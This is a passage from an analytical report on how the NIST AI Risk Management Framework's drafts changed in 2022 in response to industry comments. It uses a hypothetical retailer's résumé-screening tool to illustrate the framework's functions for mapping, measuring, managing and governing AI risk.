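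Microsoft had almost certainly supplied some of the wording in the August draft. Both its comments and the draft describe reliability as a goal for "overall correctness of model operation under the conditions of expected use". They also distinguish security from resilience in nearly the same words. Resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an attack, while security includes resilience and also covers ways to avoid attacks. If criminals knock out the bank's network and it is running again within an hour, the network is resilient, but its security has failed. Avanade's reviewer had asked for a cleaner separation, in which security meant preventing attacks and resilience meant continuing to operate through them. In September, Microsoft (2022) welcomed the way NIST had "taken on board feedback from Microsoft and others".

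NIST also removed a sentence on fairness from the March draft after Google objected to it. NIST had written that "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence", even when the system satisfies measures of fairness. Google replied that harm comes from how people design, deploy and use a system, and that facial recognition can unlock a phone or track a suspect. Both Google and the Information Technology Industry Council asked what fairness required beyond the absence of harmful bias. NIST answered that a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, for example.

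NIST did not add misuse, alignment, equity or documentation to the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The new definition of security covers unauthorized use, which includes some of what Schuett and Anderljung called abuse, but it does not cover misuse by authorized users. NIST met half of IBM's request by extending transparency to whether people know they are interacting with an AI system.

In March, NIST compared its terms with three policy documents: the OECD's recommendation on AI, the EU's proposed AI Act, and Executive Order 13960, which sets principles for how US federal agencies use AI. It later updated the comparison for the new list.

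| NIST, August 2022 | US executive order | EU proposal | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Purposeful and performance driven; accurate, reliable and effective; regularly monitored | Technical robustness | Robustness |
| Safe | Safe | Safety | Safety |
| Fair, with bias managed | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Non-discrimination; diversity and fairness; data governance | Human-centered values and fairness |
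| Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient | Security and resilience | Security |
| Transparent and accountable | Transparent; accountable; lawful and respectful of the nation's values; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored | Transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight | Transparency and responsible disclosure; accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Understandable by experts, users and others | No entry | Explainability |
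| Privacy-enhanced | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Privacy; data governance | Human values; respect for human rights |

The match is close for safety and security and loose elsewhere. The US order's closest counterpart to fairness, privacy and part of accountability is its phrase about the nation's values. Human oversight, which Barrett and colleagues had missed in March, appears only as an EU counterpart to transparency and accountability, and environmental well-being does not appear.

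Avanade's reviewer still objected that people, not systems, are accountable, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan. It was also unclear whether the seven items were kinds of risk or ways to control risk. For example, a threat to privacy is a risk, but transparency and security are usually ways to reduce one.

NIST kept the seven-part list in version 1.0 but reordered it and narrowed the item on bias to harmful bias.

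## What the draft asked organizations to do, and the parts it left unwritten

### Who was to act

A hypothetical retailer gets 2,000 applications a month for jobs in its stores. It licenses a software vendor's tool that scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and its recruiters read only those that score 60 or more. No recruiter reads the résumé of an applicant who scores 55, and the applicant may not know that the tool exists.

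In March, NIST put the vendor and the retailer in one group, "AI system stakeholders", which it expected to be the framework's main users. The recruiters were operators, and the applicants were part of the general public. NIST wrote that members of every group would ideally take part in managing risk or have someone represent them.

Barrett and colleagues found the name of the first group confusing, because everyone in the scheme has a stake in the system. They also wanted NIST to separate developers from deployers. In the retailer's case, only the vendor can retrain the tool, and only the retailer knows which jobs it is filling and what happens to rejected applicants. They suggested dividing developers into "upstream" ones such as OpenAI, which built GPT-3, and "downstream" ones that build applications on such models. One company can have several of these roles, so they thought NIST might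 define the groups by activity. They also noted that NIST had left out the workers who label training data, whose decisions affect what a system learns.

NIST organized the August version by activity, placing "AI actors" along the system's life cycle. An appendix describes design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring as separate tasks, and has further entries for testers, buyers and outside suppliers. Under this scheme, the vendor designs and develops the tool, the retailer buys and deploys it, and the recruiters operate it. Data labelers still had no entry of their own. The applicants are now "affected individuals", whose role NIST described as consultative.

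NIST wrote of a "collective responsibility" among these actors, but the Core's tables did not assign items to any of them. If the tool discriminates, the vendor and the retailer can each interpret the item on bias as the other's job.

### Map: describing the system and its setting

The Core is a set of tables. Each row states an outcome as if the organization had already achieved it, such as "Risk tolerances are determined", and leaves the organization to decide how to achieve it.

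In the Map function, an organization works out what a system is for and what could go wrong. The retailer would record the tool's purpose (choosing whom to interview), its business reason (recruiters spend 50 hours a week reading résumés), and who will use it. It would consult recruiters and applicants and turn what they say into requirements. It would also set its risk tolerance, in this case that no group's chance of passing the screen may fall below 80 percent of another group's, a rule of thumb that US agencies used to spot possible hiring discrimination.

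The other three categories of Map cover the system's task and data, its benefits and costs, and its harms. The retailer learns that the vendor trained the tool on past hires, most of them men. It compares the tool with its current practice of reading every application, and limits the tool to applications for sales assistant jobs. It then lists possible harms and estimates their likelihood, partly from public reports of incidents with similar systems.

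In the last item under Map in the March draft, NIST asked organizations to establish that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, ideally in the judgment of an independent third party or of experts who did not build it. The retailer could hardly know this yet, because it had not tested the tool. In August NIST asked only that organizations base the comparison on an analysis of impacts and their likelihood, though it still expected Map to provide enough information for a "go/no-go decision". Avanade's reviewer found the new wording imprecise, since NIST asked organizations to weigh "benefits versus impacts" after telling them that impacts could be positive.

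The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) also wanted Map to cover unintended uses. For instance, a store manager might run current employees' résumés through the tool to decide whom to promote. The August draft has an item on feedback about unanticipated harm, but none on listing likely unintended uses in advance.

ITI also asked NIST to distinguish systems that face humans, such as hiring tools, from systems that analyze things like weather data or factory defects. It argued that applying the same requirements to both would be onerous and hinder innovation. The distinction is useful for setting priorities, but it can mislead, because an error in a system that analyzes road conditions could kill a driver even though the system has no human user. NIST did not adopt the distinction in August. In version 1.0, it wrote that systems whose outputs affect people, directly or indirectly,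 may deserve higher initial priority, which would cover the road system too.

### Measure: testing the system

In the March draft's Measure function, an organization chooses metrics, evaluates the system and gathers feedback from experts. A single subcategory covers accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience, explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and bias.

The retailer runs the tool on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The tool passes 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the retailer's minimum of 80 percent. Experienced recruiters also read a sample of the rejected résumés to see whether the tool is discarding good candidates.

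In August NIST replaced the crowded subcategory with separate items on validity and reliability, safety, bias, security and resilience, explanation, and privacy. It also asked organizations to document the risks they had decided not to measure, and to involve people who had not built the system in regular assessments. These changes would make it harder for the retailer to report a good accuracy score and skip the comparison between men and women.

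The new list had no item for transparency and accountability, one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and its item on bias covered only "computational" bias, which comes from data and algorithms. That item would cover the difference between 30 and 21 percent, but not recruiters who invite fewer of the women the tool passes. NIST closed both gaps in version 1.0.

Avanade's reviewer raised a more basic objection to the March table, that a poor score on one of these properties is not in itself a risk. If half the users cannot understand a system's explanations because they speak another language, the designers have misunderstood their users, and there is no likelihood to estimate. This is a fair point about definitions, but organizations would still need the measurements to find out who could be harmed. The reviewer's August comment is harder to answer. An organization cannot easily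 compare how well it has explained a model with how safe the model is, so it will struggle to decide which problem to fix first.

ITI thought organizations could describe some AI risks only in words or rough grades because they lacked reliable ways to measure them. It recommended the annexes of ISO/IEC 31010, an international standard that compares risk assessment techniques.

### Manage: deploying, restricting or withdrawing

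After measuring the risks, an organization ranks them by impact, likelihood, the resources needed to address them and the methods available. It then plans a response to each risk. In the March draft, NIST described three outcomes for the system as a whole: deploy it as it is, deploy it with more testing or other controls, or decommission it.

Deploying the tool as it is would breach the retailer's own limit, but withdrawing it would bring back the 50 hours of reading, so the retailer restricts it. The tool may suggest an order for reading the résumés, but recruiters read them all while the vendor revises the model. Three months later, the retailer repeats the test on another 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool passes 290 of the men and 250 of the women. The women's rate is now 86 percent of the men's. The retailer lets the tool reject applicants again, with a monthly test, a way for applicants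 to appeal and a procedure for switching the tool off. The retailer would have withdrawn the tool if the figure had stayed at 70 percent.

NIST left the limit to each organization, so a competitor with the same test results could have set its limit at 60 percent and deployed the first version unchanged. It would have followed the Core just as faithfully, although it might have broken employment law.

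Recruiters are a weaker safeguard than they may seem. In August NIST warned that the people who oversee AI systems often know their own field but cannot supervise a system they had no part in building. A recruiter can judge a résumé without being able to tell why the tool gave it a score of 55. NIST suggested recording how often people overrule a system and why. If the recruiters had followed the tool's suggestions in 398 of 400 cases, the retailer would need to find out whether they were checking those suggestions.

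Avanade's reviewer also doubted that companies would give enough weight to harm outside the company. NIST wanted organizations to make AI part of enterprise risk management, the process by which a company tracks threats to itself. The retailer's list of risks would naturally include lawsuits and missed talent, but it might omit the harm to a qualified woman who spends another six months out of work. NIST wrote that organizations should be mindful of risks to society, but the reviewer expected a company comparing all its risks to spend its money protecting its own assets.

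Another dispute was about how organizations should respond when something goes wrong. ITI asked for a fifth function, "Respond", arguing that some incidents are inevitable however well an organization manages risk. NIST's cybersecurity framework already had a function with that name. If the retailer finds that the tool has rejected every two-column résumé for a month, someone has to halt the tool, reread the résumés and tell the applicants. The March draft mentioned incident response in a list of monitoring plans but didn't describe what a response should involve. ITI also proposed a database of good practices and pointed to the OECD's planned framework for reporting AI incidents. NIST kept four functions in August, but added an item to Govern on identifying incidents and sharing information about them.

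### Govern: policies, people and suppliers

Govern covers the organization rather than a single system. Its six categories in the March draft were policies, accountability, workforce diversity, a culture that communicates about risk, attention to affected communities, and suppliers. The retailer would decide who is in charge of the tool, train its recruiters, and plan what to do if the vendor's service fails. Its executives would take ultimate responsibility for the decision to deploy it.

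NIST listed Govern last, although it assumed an organization would have a governance structure before starting the other functions. In August it moved Govern to the front and wrote that most users would then go on to Map. It still allowed them to perform the functions in any order. Avanade's reviewer thought it would be better to recommend an order and let organizations adjust it.

The August version of Govern opens with a new item on understanding, managing and documenting legal requirements. The March draft had mentioned compliance in the text but not in the table. Under this item, the retailer would have to check employment law before choosing its 80 percent limit. The March draft had also covered suppliers only in Govern, and in August NIST added a category on third parties to both Map and Manage.

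### How the Core grew, and what commenters still wanted

| Function | March: categories / subcategories | August: categories / subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 / 16 | 5 / 18 |
| Measure | 3 / 7 | 4 / 18 |
| Manage | 3 / 8 | 4 / 9 |
| Govern | 6 / 13 | 6 / 15 |
| Total | 16 / 44 | 19 / 60 |

The Measure function accounts for 11 of the 16 additional subcategories. NIST also numbered every item so that a company or regulator could cite "Measure 2.6" instead of describing a cell in a table.

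The growth partly addressed the most common complaint, which was a lack of detail. Barrett and colleagues had written that the functions, categories and subcategories needed more detail to be practical for many users, and had asked for specific methods. ITI did not consider the March text specific enough to implement effectively. The August items are more precise about what to examine but still give little guidance on how to do it. The retailer cannot tell from "Computational bias is evaluated regularly" which groups to compare, how many résumés to test or how large a gap matters.

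More detail both helps and burdens small companies. In March, NIST wrote only that they face different challenges from large ones, and Avanade's reviewer suggested adding that small companies can manage risk well with less analysis and investment. In August, NIST let organizations choose from the categories and subcategories instead of applying all 60, but it gave no advice on which to choose first.

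ITI also wanted NIST to align the framework with two international standards then under development, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 5338 on the AI life cycle. A multinational company might otherwise have to document the same work in two formats. Barrett and colleagues thought the draft was already broadly in line with such standards, but advised NIST to check again as the standards developed. In August NIST borrowed several definitions from ISO, but did not link the items of the Core to ISO's standards. It invited outsiders to contribute "crosswalks", documents that match the items of one framework to those of another. ITI had asked for one between the AI framework and NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks.

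### Tiers, profiles and the test of effectiveness

The Implementation Tiers, which NIST had dropped and did not bring back, were modeled on its cybersecurity framework, where four tiers from "Partial" to "Adaptive" describe how thoroughly an organization manages risk. Tiers could have helped the retailer judge whether one part-time analyst was enough to oversee its tool. Barrett and colleagues expected them to have little value for many users, and worried that people would confuse them with the risk tiers of the EU's proposed AI Act. The EU's tiers rank systems by how dangerous they are, and hiring tools were in the high-risk group, so a retailer in NIST's top tier could still be running a high-risk system.

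The March draft had one paragraph on profiles, which apply the Core to a particular use, and a note that NIST would develop them later. In August NIST described two kinds. A use-case profile covers an application, and NIST's first example was hiring. A temporal profile describes an organization's current or target state, so the retailer could compare the two and plan how to close the gap. Temporal profiles do part of what tiers would have done, but without a common scale. NIST supplied no finished profile or template. Avanade's reviewer doubted that profiles would help much, because organizations with similar functions still differ greatly, and asked for a few case studies instead. According to its framework page, NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure on April 7, 2026.

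The March section on whether the framework works was equally short. NIST encouraged organizations to evaluate periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk, and left the rest for later. In August it added nine expected benefits, such as better documentation, clearer procedures for deciding whether to deploy, and more capacity for testing. All nine concern an organization's processes, knowledge or culture. The retailer could achieve all of them and still turn away qualified women as often as before. NIST planned to work later on ways to measure improvements in the AI systems themselves.

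### From the Practice Guide to the Playbook

NIST planned the Practice Guide as an online collection of examples and practices, with regular updates and outside contributions, to supply the practical detail that the Core lacked. No text was available in April, so commenters could only say what they hoped it would contain. Barrett and colleagues did not think the framework was specific enough for various uses, but added that the right level of detail would depend partly on the guide. They wanted it to include common pitfalls, remedies, and lists of unintended harms that AI systems had caused or could cause. ITI called the guide "imperative" for making the framework usable. It asked NIST to provide a searchable online catalog of references, like the one it maintained for cybersecurity, and to acknowledge where no standard yet existed for a subcategory.

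The August draft of the Playbook offered suggested actions, references and further guidance for Govern and Map, and NIST promised to add Measure and Manage later. So the retailer could get help with writing its policies and describing its tool, but not with testing the tool for bias or deciding what to do about the result. Commenters had most wanted concrete methods for those two steps. NIST planned to review suggestions for the Playbook twice a year and to publish the first full edition in January 2023.

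### Diversity and the environment, from 2022 to 2026

Two of the six March categories under Govern concerned whose views organizations should consider when making decisions about AI. Under one, organizations were to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and have a team with varied backgrounds and disciplines inform those decisions. NIST argued in August that diverse teams notice more problems because they share assumptions more openly. At the retailer, someone who had taken five years off to raise children might be the first to ask how the tool scores a gap in employment.

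Another category called for organizations to take full account of diversity, equity, inclusion, accessibility and cultural considerations from communities that a system could affect. Avanade's reviewer pointed out that neither of its subcategories really addressed these considerations. One concerned feedback from outsiders, and the other gave teams the power to decide "if and how" to develop and deploy a system.

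In August NIST renamed this category "robust stakeholder engagement", which fit the first subcategory better. It replaced the second subcategory with an item on building outsiders' feedback into a system's design, so Govern no longer explicitly included the power to decide against a system. NIST kept the category on workforce diversity and added accessibility to it. It also added an item on demographic diversity to Map, and one on the environmental impact of training and managing models to Measure. All three additions remained in version 1.0, with some changes in wording and numbering.

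These provisions became a political issue under the second Trump administration. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The instruction clearly applies to the workforce category, but less clearly to the category about outside feedback, which NIST had already reworded in August 2022. The environmental item is harder to judge because it covers the impact of training models but doesn't mention climate change.

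By early December 2026, NIST had apparently not published a revised framework. The notice and the one on NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) both describe a new version as "in progress". By September 30, 2026, the agency's web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.
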